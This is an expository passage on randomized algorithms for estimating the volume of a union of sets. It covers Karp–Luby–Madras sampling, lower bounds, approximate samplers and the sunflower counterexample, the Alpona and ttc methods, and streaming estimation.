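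Counting a point as 0 or 1 adds randomness, so this method needs more samples. Its relative variance (the variance of one sample's result divided by the square of the mean) is (1 − ρ)/ρ, which can be as large as n − 1. Chebyshev's inequality guarantees a relative error of at most ε with probability 3/4 if the number of samples is at least 4/ε² times the relative variance, so 4(n − 1)/ε² samples are always enough. For three sets and an error of 10%, that is 800 samples.

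With weights of 1/m, the relative variance is

(average of m) × (average of 1/m) − 1,

where both averages are over the union. For the rectangles it is 0.149, compared with 0.412 for the first-set rule. Owen, Maximov and Chertkov (2017), in *Importance sampling the union of rare events*, prove that it never exceeds (n + 1/n − 2)/4, or about a quarter of the worst case for the first-set rule. The maximum occurs when half of the union lies in just one set and the other half lies in all n.

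The formula shows that the estimate's accuracy depends on how much the cover number varies from place to place, so heavy overlap alone doesn't make it inaccurate. For the ten identical boxes whose truncated inclusion–exclusion sums ranged from −125 to 127, every point has a weight of 1/10, so one sample gives the exact volume. The first-set rule counts only a tenth of the points here, so its relative variance is 9.

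The weighted estimate is also useful when failures are rare. Every weight lies between 1/n and 1, so the estimate, like the true volume, always lies between S₁/n and S₁ and can't be zero. If no sampled point lies in more than one set, the estimate is S₁, the union bound, which is then probably close to the true volume.

Owen and colleagues use the method to estimate the probability that random supply and demand will overload an electricity grid. Each way the grid can fail corresponds to a half-space, and the state of the grid follows a normal distribution, so the method measures probability instead of volume. In one group of examples, with 5,772 half-spaces in 326 dimensions, some failure probabilities were below 10⁻²². With 10,000 samples, the relative standard error was about 0.24%. Simulating the grid directly would take more than 10²⁷ samples to match that error.

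These methods can still be slow when n is large. Karp states in a 1991 survey of randomised algorithms that 4.5·n·ln(2/δ)/ε² weighted samples are enough to keep the chance of an error larger than ε below δ. Each sample may take n tests, so the total is of order n²/ε². For 10,000 sets and an error of 1%, this means about a trillion tests, before multiplying by the constant 4.5·ln(2/δ).

### Waiting times instead of cover numbers

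In 1989 Karp, Luby and Neal Madras removed a factor of n from the running time. After drawing a point, their algorithm tests sets chosen uniformly at random, with replacement, until one contains the point, so it never has to compute the point's cover number. If the cover number is m, each test succeeds with probability m/n, and the number of tests t averages n/m. The ratio t/n therefore has expected value 1/m and can replace the weight.

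This makes each sample less precise but usually much cheaper. Averaged over all the points the algorithm might draw, a search takes E[t] = nρ tests. To see what this does to the total cost, we also need the average of t². For a search with success probability m/n, it is less than 2(n/m)². Since n/m is at most n, this is at most 2n times the average length of the search, and so over all points

E[t²] < 2n·E[t].

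The relative variance is therefore less than 2n/E[t], so fewer than 2n/(E[t]·ε²) samples are enough for a relative standard error of ε. Each sample takes E[t] tests on average, so E[t] cancels and the expected total is less than 2n/ε² tests. More overlap between the sets can increase the number of samples needed, but it shortens the average search.

We don't know ρ in advance, so we can't say how many samples will be enough. The algorithm gets round this by fixing the total number of tests, which is why Karp, Luby and Madras call it self-adjusting. Bringmann and Friedrich give a version for sets in d-dimensional space:

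1. Add up the volumes of the sets to get S₁, and let T = 24 ln 2·(1 + ε)·n/ε².
2. Choose a set with probability proportional to its volume, and draw a uniform point from it.
3. Test random sets until one contains the point, then go back to step 2.
4. Stop when the total number of tests reaches T. If M searches have finished, return T·S₁/(n·M).

For the three rectangles and ε = 0.1, T is about 5,490. A search takes 3 × 17/24 = 2.125 tests on average, so about 2,584 searches finish, and the estimate is 5,490 × 24/(3 × 2,584), or about 17.0.

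The estimate is within 10% of the true area if M is between 2,349 and 2,870. For M to be smaller, the first 2,349 searches would have to take over 10% more tests than expected. Bringmann and Friedrich, following the original proof, show that k searches take more than 1 + ε times the expected number of tests with probability at most e^(−ρε²k/8). The constant 24 ln 2 makes the exponent −3 ln 2 here, so the probability is at most 1/8. The probability that M is too large is also at most 1/8, so the estimate is within 10% with probability at least 3/4.

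The bound is conservative, since the actual standard error after 5,490 tests is about 1.8%. With so few sets, however, it is better to test each point against all of them. The same 5,490 tests would then give the exact cover numbers of 1,830 points, with a standard error of 0.9%.

Waiting times need fewer tests than exact cover numbers when there are many sets and the cover number varies a lot. Suppose half of the union lies in only one of 10,000 sets and the other half lies in all of them. Reaching a standard error of 1% takes about 2.5 × 10¹¹ tests with exact cover numbers and about 10⁸ with waiting times.

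The speedup comes from testing the sets in random order. The first-set rule can achieve it too, if we shuffle the list once at the start and stop each search at the first set that contains the point. In a shuffled list, the first of the m sets that contain the point is at position (n + 1)/(m + 1) on average. Without shuffling, the sets that cover most of the sampled points may all be at the end of the list, which would make almost every search long.

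For boxes, each test compares at most d coordinates with the ends of a box, so the running time is of order nd/ε². For 10,000 boxes in ten dimensions and ε = 1%, T is about 1.7 billion tests, which take about half a minute at a billion comparisons per second. For the same number of boxes in three dimensions, sampling is slower than Chan's exact algorithm, which takes about a million steps. The dimension appears in the exponent of the exact running time but only as a factor in the sampling time.

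No step depends on the shape of the sets, so the algorithm works for any sets that support the three queries of the oracle model. In *Geometric Kernel Diversity*, Ban, Roh and colleagues (2026) apply it to solids under hill-shaped surfaces. They measure how varied a collection of data points is by centring a solid of volume 1 on each point and taking the volume of the union, which is 1 for identical points and almost n for n widely separated points. They give exact algorithms for up to three dimensions and use sampling in higher ones. General polytopes are less convenient in high dimensions, because their volumes can only be approximated and random points drawn from them are only approximately uniform.

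### Failing components and Boolean formulas

Karp and Luby's 1983 report is about reliability. Their algorithm takes as input the failure probability of each component of a system and a list of failure sets. The system fails if every component in at least one of these sets fails.

Suppose, as a small example, that three links join three computers in a triangle, and each link fails independently with probability 1/10. Any two failed links cut off a computer, so there are three failure sets, each with probability 1/100. Their probabilities add up to 0.03. With probability 0.027, exactly two links fail and one failure set occurs. With probability 0.001, all three links fail and all three sets occur. The network therefore fails with probability 0.028, and ρ is 0.028/0.03, or about 0.93. To draw a sample, the algorithm chooses one of the failure sets at random, makes both of its links fail, and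 lets the third fail with probability 1/10.

The list of failure sets is a DNF formula, with one variable per component and one term per failure set. Counting the solutions of a DNF formula is the special case where every variable is true with probability 1/2. A term that fixes k of the d variables has 2^(d−k) solutions, and we can draw one at random by setting those k variables as the term requires and tossing a coin for each of the rest. Counting the formula's solutions exactly is #P-hard, but Karp and Luby's method estimates the number in polynomial time.

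The boxes in the last section's #P-hardness proof encode DNF formulas, with one box per term and one unit cube per solution. This algorithm was designed for that kind of input. The overlap between the boxes makes their exact volume intractable to compute, but approximating it takes only a number of tests proportional to n/ε².

A large network has too many failure sets to list. A network of N computers can break into two groups in 2^(N−1) − 1 ways, which is about 6 × 10²⁹ for a hundred computers. David Karger found in 1995 that we can ignore most of these cuts, and Oveis Gharan sets out the argument for a network in which every link fails with the same probability p. Let k be the smallest number of links whose failure splits the network, so that the network fails with probability at least p^k. If p^k is greater than about ε/N⁴, failures are common enough that we can estimate their probability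 by simulating the network directly. Otherwise, the chance that at least one cut outside the N⁴ smallest fails is less than ε·p^k, so we can run the DNF algorithm on those N⁴ alone. For a hundred computers, this leaves at most 100 million cuts. Bringmann and colleagues note that the fastest current algorithms for network reliability no longer use union estimation.

Burkhardt, Harris and Schmitt (2026) point out in *Scalable Algorithms for Approximate DNF Model Counting* that the original algorithm for DNF counting wastes time by choosing a value for every variable before it tests any terms. Most terms fail after a few variables are checked, so their "lazy" version chooses each value only when a test needs it.

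They also developed a method that tests the terms in a fixed order. For each sampled assignment, it draws a random whole number R that is at least m with probability 1/m, for every m. It then goes through the terms, counting those that the assignment satisfies, and stops as soon as the count exceeds R. An assignment that satisfies m terms reaches the end of the list with probability 1/m, so the fraction of assignments that do again estimates ρ. In theory this method takes slightly more steps than the lazy one, by a factor of log(1/ρ), but in practice it is faster because it uses fewer random numbers and reads the terms from memory in sequence. The table gives the running times, in seconds, needed for a 95% chance of an error below 5% on formulas with equal numbers of variables and terms.

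| Variables and terms | Karp–Luby–Madras | Lazy version | Fixed order |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 4.0 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| 10,000 | 245 | 7.9 | 1.2 |
| 100,000 | 19,836 | 112 | 12.1 |
| 1,000,000 | more than a day | 2,175 | 139 |

Part of the improvement comes from a tighter stopping rule. The fixed-order method stops after a set number of successes, and standard bounds for coin tosses then give the error. To get within 10% of the true volume with probability 3/4, it needs 418 successes. On the three rectangles this would take about 590 sampled points, less than a quarter of the 2,584 above.

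### Why fewer queries are not enough

All these improvements leave the number of tests at order n/ε² or slightly above. Bringmann and colleagues proved that any algorithm in the oracle model needs on the order of n/ε² queries to achieve relative error ε with probability at least 2/3, even if it has unlimited computing time and can query any point. The best previous lower bound was of order n + 1/ε². For 10,000 sets and an error of 1%, the old bound gives 20,000 queries and the new one gives 100 million.

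The proof starts from a problem called Gap-Hamming. Given two hidden lists of ℓ signs, each plus or minus, the task is to decide whether they agree in noticeably more than half of the positions or noticeably fewer. For ℓ = 100, the two cases are at least 55 agreements and at most 45. Two random lists typically agree in about 50 positions, give or take 5, so the gap is no bigger than the usual random variation. Researchers had already proved that any algorithm must read a constant fraction of the ℓ signs to tell the two cases apart.

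We now turn each list into a shape by placing a unit square in each of 100 columns, above a horizontal line if the sign is plus and below it if the sign is minus. In each column, the two lists' squares add 1 to the area of the union if the signs agree, because the squares coincide, and 2 if they differ. The union therefore has area 145 if there are 55 agreements and 155 if there are 45. An estimate with a relative error of 2.5% is enough to distinguish these cases, so it solves the Gap-Hamming problem. The same argument with ℓ = 1/(16ε²) shows that, for general ε, even two sets require on the order of 1/ε² queries.

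To bring in the factor n, Bringmann and colleagues represent each list by n shapes instead of one, and make each sign about n times as hard to discover. They hide the signs in two ways:

- They cut every square into n vertical strips and deal these out at random, one to each of the n shapes, with a new shuffle for every column. Asking whether a shape contains a point then reveals the sign only if the point is in the strip that this shape received, which takes on the order of n guesses to find.
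- They add a long horizontal band to all the shapes, with n times the area of one shape's strips. A random point from a shape falls in the band n times out of n + 1, and points in the band reveal nothing about the signs.

Every shape has the same area, so volume queries don't help either. The band belongs to all the shapes, so it counts only once in the union's area. If each strip has area 1, the band has area 100n and the union has area 245n or 255n. An algorithm with a relative error of 1/60 can still tell these apart, but it has to discover a constant fraction of the signs, which takes about n queries per sign.

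Bringmann and colleagues use a data-compression argument to show that an algorithm cannot save queries by choosing its guesses cleverly. In one column, the assignment of strips to shapes is a random ordering of n items, and no method can record such an ordering in fewer than log₂(n!) bits on average. Suppose an algorithm often found a matching strip and shape within a small fraction of n guesses. We could then record which guess succeeded instead of the match itself, and rerun the algorithm later to recover the match. Each early success would save several bits, and if these happened too often, the average length of the record would fall below log₂(n!) bits.

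The hard shapes are nonconvex combs, each a band with strips sticking out above and below. An algorithm designed for polytopes, or given their inequalities, can use more information than the proof allows. For boxes in a fixed dimension, Bringmann and colleagues use the corner coordinates to get below n/ε² when ε is small.

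## Sampling from polytopes when volumes and samples are only approximate

For boxes, we can quickly compute the exact volumes and draw the exact random samples that the Karp–Luby–Madras algorithm needs. For general polytopes in two or three dimensions, we can do both by cutting each polytope into triangles or tetrahedra, but in high dimensions this takes far too many pieces. We then use random walks for both, and errors that seem harmless in each polytope can still make the estimate of the union's volume badly wrong.

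### Random walks inside a polytope

A common choice is the hit-and-run walk. Each step picks a random direction, finds the chord of the polytope through the current point in that direction, and moves to a uniformly random point on the chord. For example, from the point (1, 1) in rectangle A, a diagonal direction can give the chord from (0, 0) to (2, 2). After many steps, the distribution of the current point is almost uniform over the polytope, but never exactly uniform.

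Random points can also be used to estimate the volume. Kook and Zhang (2024), in *Rényi-infinity constrained sampling with d³ membership queries*, describe the original method of Dyer, Frieze and Kannan, which starts with a ball inside the polytope and enlarges it in stages, multiplying the radius by 2^(1/d) each time. At each stage, the part of the ball inside the polytope has at most twice the volume of the previous part. At least half the random points from the larger part should land in the smaller one, so the ratio of the two volumes is easy to estimate. Multiplying these ratios by the volume of the first ball gives an estimate of the polytope's volume. The original method took about d²³ membership tests. Newer methods replace the balls with bell-shaped distributions of increasing width, and take about d³ tests if the polytope isn't too elongated.

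### Three error tolerances

Bringmann and Friedrich prove that the union algorithm still works if the answers to its queries are slightly wrong. They allow three kinds of error:

- The membership test may be wrong on a region with up to ε_P times the volume of the set.
- The reported volume may have a relative error of up to ε_V.
- The density of the random points may differ from the uniform density by up to ε_S at every point of the set.

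The algorithm stays the same, but the total number of tests becomes

T = 24 ln 2·(1 + ε′)·n/(ε′² − 8(C − 1)n),

where ε′ = (ε − ε_V)/(1 + ε_V) and

C = (1 + ε_S)(1 + ε_V)(1 + nε_P)/((1 − ε_V)(1 − ε_P)).

Without errors, C is 1 and this is the formula for exact queries. As the errors grow, the denominator falls to zero and the guarantee fails, because drawing more points doesn't correct a systematic error.

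To keep T of order n/ε², it is enough for ε_V and ε_S to be at most ε²/(47n) and for ε_P to be at most ε²/(47n²). With 200 sets and ε = 10%, the first tolerance is about one in a million and the second about five in a billion. The formula then gives 1.15 million tests, compared with 366,000 for exact queries. If a volume query takes time V, a random point S and a membership test P, the whole algorithm takes time of order

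n·V + (n/ε²)·(S + P).

The tolerances are so small because the proof introduces a factor of C for every random point. There can be on the order of n/ε² points, so C can exceed 1 only by about ε²/n. The tolerance for membership errors must be even smaller because the tests for the n sets may all err in different places.

For convex sets, Bringmann and Friedrich use random-walk methods that need about d⁴/ε_V² membership tests for a volume and d³/ε_S² for a random point. Substituting the tolerances gives a total of about

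n³d³/ε⁴·(d + 1/ε²)

tests, ignoring logarithms. Unions of polytopes therefore have an FPRAS, even though computing their volume exactly is #P-hard already for boxes.

The factor n³ makes this slow, and much of that factor comes from the accuracy required of the volumes. A direct calculation shows that the algorithm tolerates much larger volume errors. Suppose the random points are exactly uniform but each reported volume V′ᵢ is rᵢ times the true volume. The expected contribution to the estimate at any point of the union is then the average of rᵢ over the sets that contain the point, when it should be 1. If every rᵢ is within 5% of 1, the expected estimate is therefore off by at most 5%, however many sets there are. For example, reporting the area of rectangle A as 8.4 instead of 8 moves the expected estimate from 17 to 17.32, an error of 1.9%.

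The algorithm isn't limited to convex sets. Bringmann and Friedrich list several other classes:

- balls, cylinders and other products of a box and a ball, which allow exact queries
- any set obtained by stretching, rotating, shearing or shifting a set that supports the queries
- star-shaped bodies, which contain at least one point from which the whole body is visible
- "schlicht domains", where the limits on each coordinate are functions of the coordinates before it

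Sampling a random point from a star-shaped body takes more computation if the whole body is visible from only a small part of it. For a schlicht domain, we can draw one coordinate at a time if the necessary integrals are easy to compute. For example, the slice of the triangle 0 ≤ x₁ ≤ 1, 0 ≤ x₂ ≤ x₁ at x₁ has length x₁, so we set x₁ to the square root of a uniform random number between 0 and 1, then draw x₂ uniformly between 0 and x₁.

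### A sampler that misses the petals

The accuracy of a random walk is usually stated as a total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same region. If a sampler is within 0.005 of uniform, the probability it gives any region differs from the correct one by at most 0.5 percentage points. In November 2026 Banerjee and colleagues showed that guaranteeing a fixed error of this kind for each set isn't enough to estimate the volume of a union.

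Their counterexample is a "sunflower", in which all the bodies share a common core and each has one small petal that belongs to no other body. With three bodies in the plane, the core is an equilateral triangle, and each body adds a shallow triangle to a different side. For 200 bodies, the core is a regular simplex in 199 dimensions, which generalizes the triangle and has 200 corners and 200 facets. Each body adds a pyramid to a different facet, shallow enough that the body stays convex.

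Banerjee and colleagues measure the sampling error as θ, which is twice the total variation distance. They give each petal a volume of θ/(2 − θ) times the core's. With θ = 0.01 and a core of volume 1, each petal has volume 0.005025, or 0.5% of its body. A sampler that returns only uniform points from the core misses that 0.5% and still meets its guarantee. But the 200 petals don't overlap, so their total volume is 1.005 and the union's is 2.005.

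Every sampled point lies in all 200 bodies, so the Karp–Luby–Madras algorithm estimates the volume of the union as if the bodies were almost identical. It returns about 1, half the true volume. Drawing more points doesn't help, because none of them land in a petal.

Every algorithm that can only request volumes and samples has this problem. Suppose the volume query also reports 1 for each body, which is within the permitted 1%. The answers are then the same as for 200 identical copies of the core, whose union has volume 1. Such an algorithm can't tell the two collections apart, so it fails at least half the time on at least one of them. With θ = 0.01, 45 bodies are enough to rule out a relative error of 10%.

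The theorem doesn't cover algorithms that can also run membership tests on points they choose. Such an algorithm could find the petals by running its own random walks. The Karp–Luby–Madras algorithm runs membership tests only on points that the sampler returns, so it still fails on the sunflower.

This particular example also depends on the high dimension. If the core were a regular polygon with 200 sides, triangular petals that didn't overlap could add only about 0.05% to its area, so the example would not be a problem for a network with two inputs.

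### What the counterexample means for the 2008 guarantee

The sunflower doesn't contradict the guarantee that Bringmann and Friedrich first published in 2008. They require the sampler's density to be nearly right at every point, but the faulty sampler's density is zero throughout the petals.

The definition needs a small correction, however, because it limits the absolute difference between the two densities, which depends on the units of volume. For a set of volume ten million, the uniform density is one in ten million, so a tolerance of one in a million would allow a density of zero. The proof treats ε_S as a relative error, and under that reading the sampler can't miss the petals.

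The tolerance is another safeguard, because it shrinks as the number of sets grows. Each sampled point has a weight between 0 and 1, so a total variation error of τ changes the average weight by at most τ. If the volumes are exact, the estimate therefore changes by at most τ·S₁, where S₁ is the sum of the volumes. Since S₁ is at most n times the union's volume, the relative error is at most nτ. In the sunflower, τ = 0.005 and S₁ is about 201, so the bound on the change is 1.005, almost exactly the volume the estimate misses. If τ were ε²/(47n), the relative error would be at most ε²/47, or 0.02% for ε = 10%.

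A sampler with only a total variation guarantee is therefore good enough if its error is about ε/(2n) instead of a fixed number. For n = 200 sets and ε = 10%, this is 0.00025, one twentieth of the 0.005 error in the sunflower. Banerjee and colleagues also mention a target of order ε/n, but warn that it may require a lot of computation. Hit-and-run needs only modest extra computation, because the proven number of steps grows only logarithmically as the error shrinks. Going from 0.005 to 0.00025 lengthens the walk by less than 70%.

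In 2008, it was less clear whether any fast sampler for convex bodies met the pointwise condition. Guarantees for hit-and-run and similar walks mostly bound the error in total variation or other average measures. Kook and Zhang came much closer in 2024 with a sampler whose density is at most e^ε times the uniform density everywhere. Each step adds Gaussian noise to the current point, which may move it outside the body, and then adds noise again, retrying this second move until it lands inside. For bodies that aren't too elongated, the sampler needs about d³ membership tests, a number that depends only logarithmically on the accuracy.

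An upper limit on the sampling density is enough to ensure that the petals are sampled. If the density in the core can exceed the uniform density by at most one part in a million, the core can't also receive the 0.5% of samples that should fall in the petal.

### Alpona: accurate outside a small region

Banerjee and colleagues propose a condition that is weaker than pointwise accuracy but still rules out the sunflower failure. In a tail-controlled sampler, the density is within a factor of 1 ± η of uniform except in a region that fills at most a fraction β of the body and receives at most a fraction 2β of the samples.

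The algorithm Alpona sets η = ε/32 and β = ε/(32n), so the bad regions of all n bodies add up to at most ε/32 of the union's volume. With 200 bodies and ε = 10%, a bad region fills at most 0.0016% of its body. A petal fills 0.5% of its body, so the density is nearly right in at least 99.7% of the petal.

Alpona keeps a collection of points at a common rate of p points per unit volume. It goes through the bodies one at a time:

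1. Delete every stored point that lies in the new body.
2. Estimate the body's volume to within a relative error of ε/32, and choose a random number of new points with mean p times this volume.
3. If the collection would become too large, discard each stored point with probability 1/2, halve p, and thin out the planned new points in the same way. Repeat until everything fits.
4. Draw the new points from the body and store them.

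After the last body, the estimate is the number of stored points divided by p.

For the three rectangles with p = 100, rectangle A contributes about 800 points. Adding B deletes about 200 of them and contributes 800 more, leaving about 1,400. Adding C deletes about 500 and contributes 800, leaving about 1,700, and dividing by 100 gives 17. Each part of the union keeps points only from the last rectangle that contains it, so overlaps count once.

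With the faulty sampler, each new body in the sunflower would delete all the earlier points, so only points from the last body would remain. A tail-controlled sampler leaves points in each petal, and no later body deletes them.

The published algorithm starts with p = 1 and never increases it, so the unit of volume must be small enough for the union to contain many points. Otherwise, the three rectangles would receive only about 17 points, with a standard error of 24%.

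Alpona makes n volume queries and on the order of (n/ε²)·log(n/δ) sampling queries, where δ is the allowed probability of failure. It stores at most (576/ε²)·ln(16n/δ) points, or about 545,000 for 200 bodies, ε = 10% and δ = 1/4. In the sunflower example it would draw tens of millions of points, because it needs new ones for each body. The Karp–Luby–Madras algorithm with exact queries would draw about 183,000. Alpona has the advantages of handling the bodies one at a time and having a proven guarantee when volumes are accurate only to about 0.3%, while the 2008 theorem requires one part in a million.

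If no point lies in more than τ bodies, β can be ε/(32τ). For a network whose property can fail in three ways, τ is at most 3 except on the boundaries that activation regions share, regardless of how many regions there are.

### The cost of a guaranteed sample

Banerjee and colleagues prove that hit-and-run is tail-controlled after enough steps. Suppose each body contains a ball of radius r and fits inside a ball of radius R, and the walk starts at distance d₀ from the boundary. The number of steps is then of order

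d²(R/r)²·(d log(R/d₀) + log(n/ε)).

After one step from a fixed point, the density at distance q from that point grows without bound, like q^(1−d), as q shrinks. Each further step raises the exponent by one, so after about d/2 steps the squared density has a finite integral. From then on, the error shrinks by a constant factor per step.

With this sampler, Alpona needs about n·d³(R/r)²/ε² membership tests, ignoring logarithmic factors. This is linear in the number of bodies, whereas the 2008 bound is cubic. The paper's introduction gives a smaller figure, which agrees with the full calculation only if R/r is bounded.

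The new analysis of hit-and-run contributes little to that improvement. Older results already give a tail-controlled sampler by making the total variation error very small. For bodies of bounded R/r, they give the same order of overall complexity as the new analysis unless log n exceeds about log⁴ d. In ten dimensions, ignoring constant factors, this would mean more than a trillion bodies. The new analysis reduces the complexity by the full factor of about d only when log n reaches about d·log⁴ d, which in ten dimensions would mean more than 10¹²⁰ bodies.

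The walk can be shorter if it starts from a distribution already close to uniform. *Spectral Gaps of Hit-and-Run and Coordinate Hit-and-Run* (Kook and Vempala, 2026) shows that the number of steps is then about d² times the body's Poincaré constant, which is large if the body has bottlenecks or is very long. *Presenting a proof of the Kannan-Lovász-Simonovits conjecture* (Bizeul, Klartag and Lehec, October 2026) proves that this constant has a bound independent of the dimension once the body is rescaled to have the same variance in every direction, which removes a factor of log d from the number of steps. *A Dimension-Free Bound on the Poincaré Constant of Isotropic Log-Concave Measures* (Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan, 2026) gives a bound of 25.

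Constant factors are a bigger obstacle in practice. The older hit-and-run bound that Banerjee and colleagues quote has a constant of 10¹¹ in front of d³. Even in ten dimensions, this means more than 10¹⁴ steps for one random point, or over a day at a billion steps per second, and nobody runs walks that long.

### A solver that uses much shorter walks

*A Tool for Computing and Estimating the Volume of the Solution Space* (2015) presents VolCE, a program that computes the volume of the solution space of formulas that combine linear inequalities with "and", "or" and "not". The volume is exact for medium-sized formulas and estimated for larger ones.

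*Efficient Volume Computation for SMT Formulas* (Shaw, Sarkar and Meel, 2025) presents a faster solver called ttc. One of its examples is a formula that holds if x and y are both between 20 and 40, or both between 10 and 30. The solutions form two squares, each of area 400, that overlap in an area of 100, so their union has area 700.

The ttc solver first replaces each inequality with a true/false variable and rewrites the formula in DNF. Each term then corresponds to a polytope, and the polytopes may overlap. Allowing overlap can make the list much shorter. In one case, 7 overlapping polytopes replaced 20,595 disjoint ones. The solver estimates the volume of each polytope and then applies the same delete, thin and refill procedure that Alpona later used. One difference is that the proof for ttc rounds all points to a fine grid, because the method it adapts counts the elements of finite sets.

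Shaw and colleagues tested the solver ttc on 1,131 artificial collections of rotated cubes, simplices and other polytopes, with up to 42 polytopes in up to 34 dimensions. They allowed an hour per problem and a relative error of 80%. The solver finished 1,112 problems, while polyvest, an established estimation tool, finished 145 and vinci, an exact tool, finished 142. When the allowed error was tightened to 10%, ttc still finished 1,110. On the slower problems, ttc spent over 60% of its time measuring individual polytopes, so overlap was not the main reason they were slow.

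On the 142 problems with exact answers, the median error was 5.9% and the largest was 39%, well within the 80% allowed. An exact solver could finish only these problems in an hour, so the results for the roughly 970 others could not be checked against exact answers. The tests also left out the standard benchmark formulas, because some of their regions are so thin that the competing tools treat them as having no volume.

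The theorem behind ttc doesn't apply to the program as it runs. It assumes that the density of the samples is nearly right at every point, but the known guarantees for hit-and-run control only the average error. They also require about 10¹⁰·d² steps, or four trillion in 20 dimensions. Shaw and colleagues state that ttc takes d steps, or 20, while Banerjee and colleagues state that it takes 1000d, or 20,000. Both are far fewer than the guarantees require. The volume estimates have no guarantee either, because the estimation stops when the results appear to have settled. Shaw and colleagues acknowledge these compromises and point out that polyvest involves similar ones.

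Banerjee and colleagues then looked for inputs on which ttc would fail. They built 26 unions of boxes, some of them very thin, and 20 sunflowers, and ran ttc with walks of 1000d steps and a target error of 20%. The errors tended to be larger for thinner boxes and for sunflowers with more petals, and some exceeded the 20% target.

Thin boxes slow hit-and-run down because most random directions give short chords. We can fix this by stretching a thin polytope into a rounder shape, sampling from that, and transforming the points back. The sunflowers are harder to fix because the walk has to be more accurate when there are more bodies. Unlike the sampler in the impossibility proof, the walks in these tests did visit the petals, but at somewhat the wrong rate.

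## Faster estimates for boxes, streams and changing collections

For general polytopes, the Karp–Luby–Madras algorithm must use approximate volumes and samples. For boxes, all three queries of the oracle model can be answered exactly, and the corner coordinates, which the oracle model leaves out, are also available. An algorithm that uses the coordinates isn't subject to the lower bound of order n/ε² queries, so its running time can grow with the sum of n and 1/ε² instead of their product.

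### Sorting boxes by shape

Karp–Luby–Madras looks for a box that contains a sampled point by trying random boxes one at a time. Range searching is much faster when there are many boxes. It stores the boxes in nested trees, with one level of nesting per axis, and can then determine in about log^d n steps whether any box contains a given point.

Faster tests aren't enough, because the algorithm may still need on the order of n/ε² sampled points if the cover number varies a lot. Bringmann and colleagues therefore avoid sampling from individual boxes. Their algorithm samples from the union of many boxes of similar shape:

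1. Sort the boxes into classes. Two boxes belong to the same class if, on every axis, their side lengths lie between the same two consecutive powers of two.
2. For each class, draw a grid whose cells have the smaller of these powers as their side lengths. Scatter random points at a fixed density over the cells that the boxes touch, and keep the points that lie in at least one box of the class.
3. Discard every point that also lies in a box of a later class.
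4. Divide the number of remaining points by the density.

Rectangles A and B both measure 4 × 2, so they form one class, and C, which measures 2 × 4, forms another. A fills one 4 × 2 cell of the grid for its class, and B touches that cell and three others. At a density of 100 points per unit of area, the four cells receive about 3,200 points, of which about 1,400 land in A or B. Range searching identifies about 500 of these that also lie in C, and removing them leaves 900. C touches two cells of its own grid, which receive about 1,600 points, and 800 of them land in C. The total is 1,700 points, which is divided by the density to give an estimated area of 17.

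The method draws two kinds of useless points. Some land in a cell but miss the boxes. A box is less than twice as long as a cell on each axis, so it touches at most 3^d cells, but in ten dimensions as few as one point in 59,049 (3^10) may hit a lone box. Other points hit a box but also lie in a later class. In the example, the two classes have areas of 14 and 8, a total of 22, while their union has an area of 17. With many classes, the total could be much larger than the union.

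Boxes of very different shapes can't overlap much. Suppose one box is at least n⁴/2 times as long as another on some axis. Their intersection is no longer than the shorter box on that axis, and no longer than the longer box on any other axis, so it fills at most 2/n⁴ of the longer box. There are fewer than n²/2 pairs of boxes, so all such overlaps together fill at most 1/n² of the union. If boxes in different classes always differ this much, then by the second Bonferroni inequality, the volumes of the classes add up to at most 1 + 1/n² times the volume of their union.

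The remaining classes are similar to one another, meaning their powers of two differ by a factor of less than n⁴ on every axis. Any class has fewer than (8 log₂ n)^d classes similar to it. We pick the class with the largest volume, set aside those similar to it, and repeat with the rest. Each round removes at most (8 log₂ n)^d classes, none larger than the one picked, so the volumes of all the classes add up to at most 2·(8 log₂ n)^d times the volume of the union.

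### When the new bound is smaller

The whole algorithm takes on the order of (n + 1/ε²)·log^(2d+1) n steps. The waste contributes d of the logarithmic factors, and range searching contributes the other d + 1. Bringmann and colleagues state that this improves on Karp–Luby–Madras when ε is at most 1/log^(d+1) n. For a million boxes in three dimensions, that threshold is an error of about six parts in a million.

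The number of boxes, n, must also exceed log^(2d+1) n. Another bound to compare is that of Chan's exact algorithm, which takes n^(d/2) steps. The table gives the number of boxes at which the new bound becomes the smallest, with base-2 logarithms, constant factors ignored and the most favourable choice of ε.

| Dimension d | Boxes needed to beat Karp–Luby–Madras | Boxes needed to beat the exact algorithm |
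|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 million | never |
| 3 | 8 × 10¹⁰ | 3 × 10²⁷ |
| 4 | 2 × 10¹⁵ | 2 × 10¹⁵ |
| 5 | 10²⁰ | 4 × 10¹¹ |
| 10 | 7 × 10⁴⁵ | 2 × 10⁷ |

The new bound improves most on the older methods in four dimensions. With 10¹⁸ boxes and ε = 10⁻⁹, it is 2 × 10³⁴ steps, while both older methods need 10³⁶. Nobody has a problem of that size, and in ten dimensions the logarithmic factors cancel the gain for any list of boxes that a computer could hold.

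These are worst-case bounds, and an actual run could be much faster. For 10,000 boxes in three dimensions, the bound allows waste by a factor of 2.4 million, although the class volumes can never add up to more than 10,000 times the union. If all the boxes have similar shapes, there is only one class and nothing to discard in step 3. So far the result is mainly theoretical. It shows that the product n/ε² comes from the oracle model, not from boxes themselves.

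### Reading each set once

Karp–Luby–Madras and the grid method for boxes need the whole list of sets in memory. *Estimating Size of the Union of Sets in Streaming Model* (Meel, Vinodchandran and Chakraborty, 2026) presents a method that reads the sets one at a time and discards each one before reading the next. The method first appeared in 2021, and the 2026 revision corrects errors in the original proofs and adds a version verified by the proof checker Lean.

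The method counts the elements of finite sets, so to estimate volumes we replace each region with the points of a fine grid inside it. The solver ttc and the algorithm Alpona, by Banerjee and colleagues, adapt the method's delete, thin and refill procedure to polytopes. Here the sampling rate is a probability p that starts at 1. Whenever the sample would reach a fixed limit, the method halves p and thins the sample to match. The estimate is again the number of stored points divided by p.

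For the three rectangles, take a grid with 100 points per unit of area and a limit of 1,000 stored points. A contains 800 grid points, which all fit. When B arrives, the method deletes the 200 stored points that lie in it, leaving 600. Adding B's 800 points would exceed the limit, so p drops to 1/2, and about 300 old points and 400 new ones remain. When C arrives, the method deletes about 250 of these 700 points and adds about 400, for a final sample of about 850. Dividing by 1/2 gives an estimate of 1,700 grid points, or an area of 17, with a standard error of about 2.4%.

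The proof that the estimate is accurate must account for the fact that p depends on earlier random draws. Meel and colleagues imagine a separate sample for each of the rates 1, 1/2, 1/4 and so on. The stored sample always matches the one for the current rate. If a rate's average sample size is at least a quarter of the limit, its sample is probably accurate. The method reaches a rate with a smaller average only if a sample that should fill less than half of the limit fills all of it, which is very unlikely.

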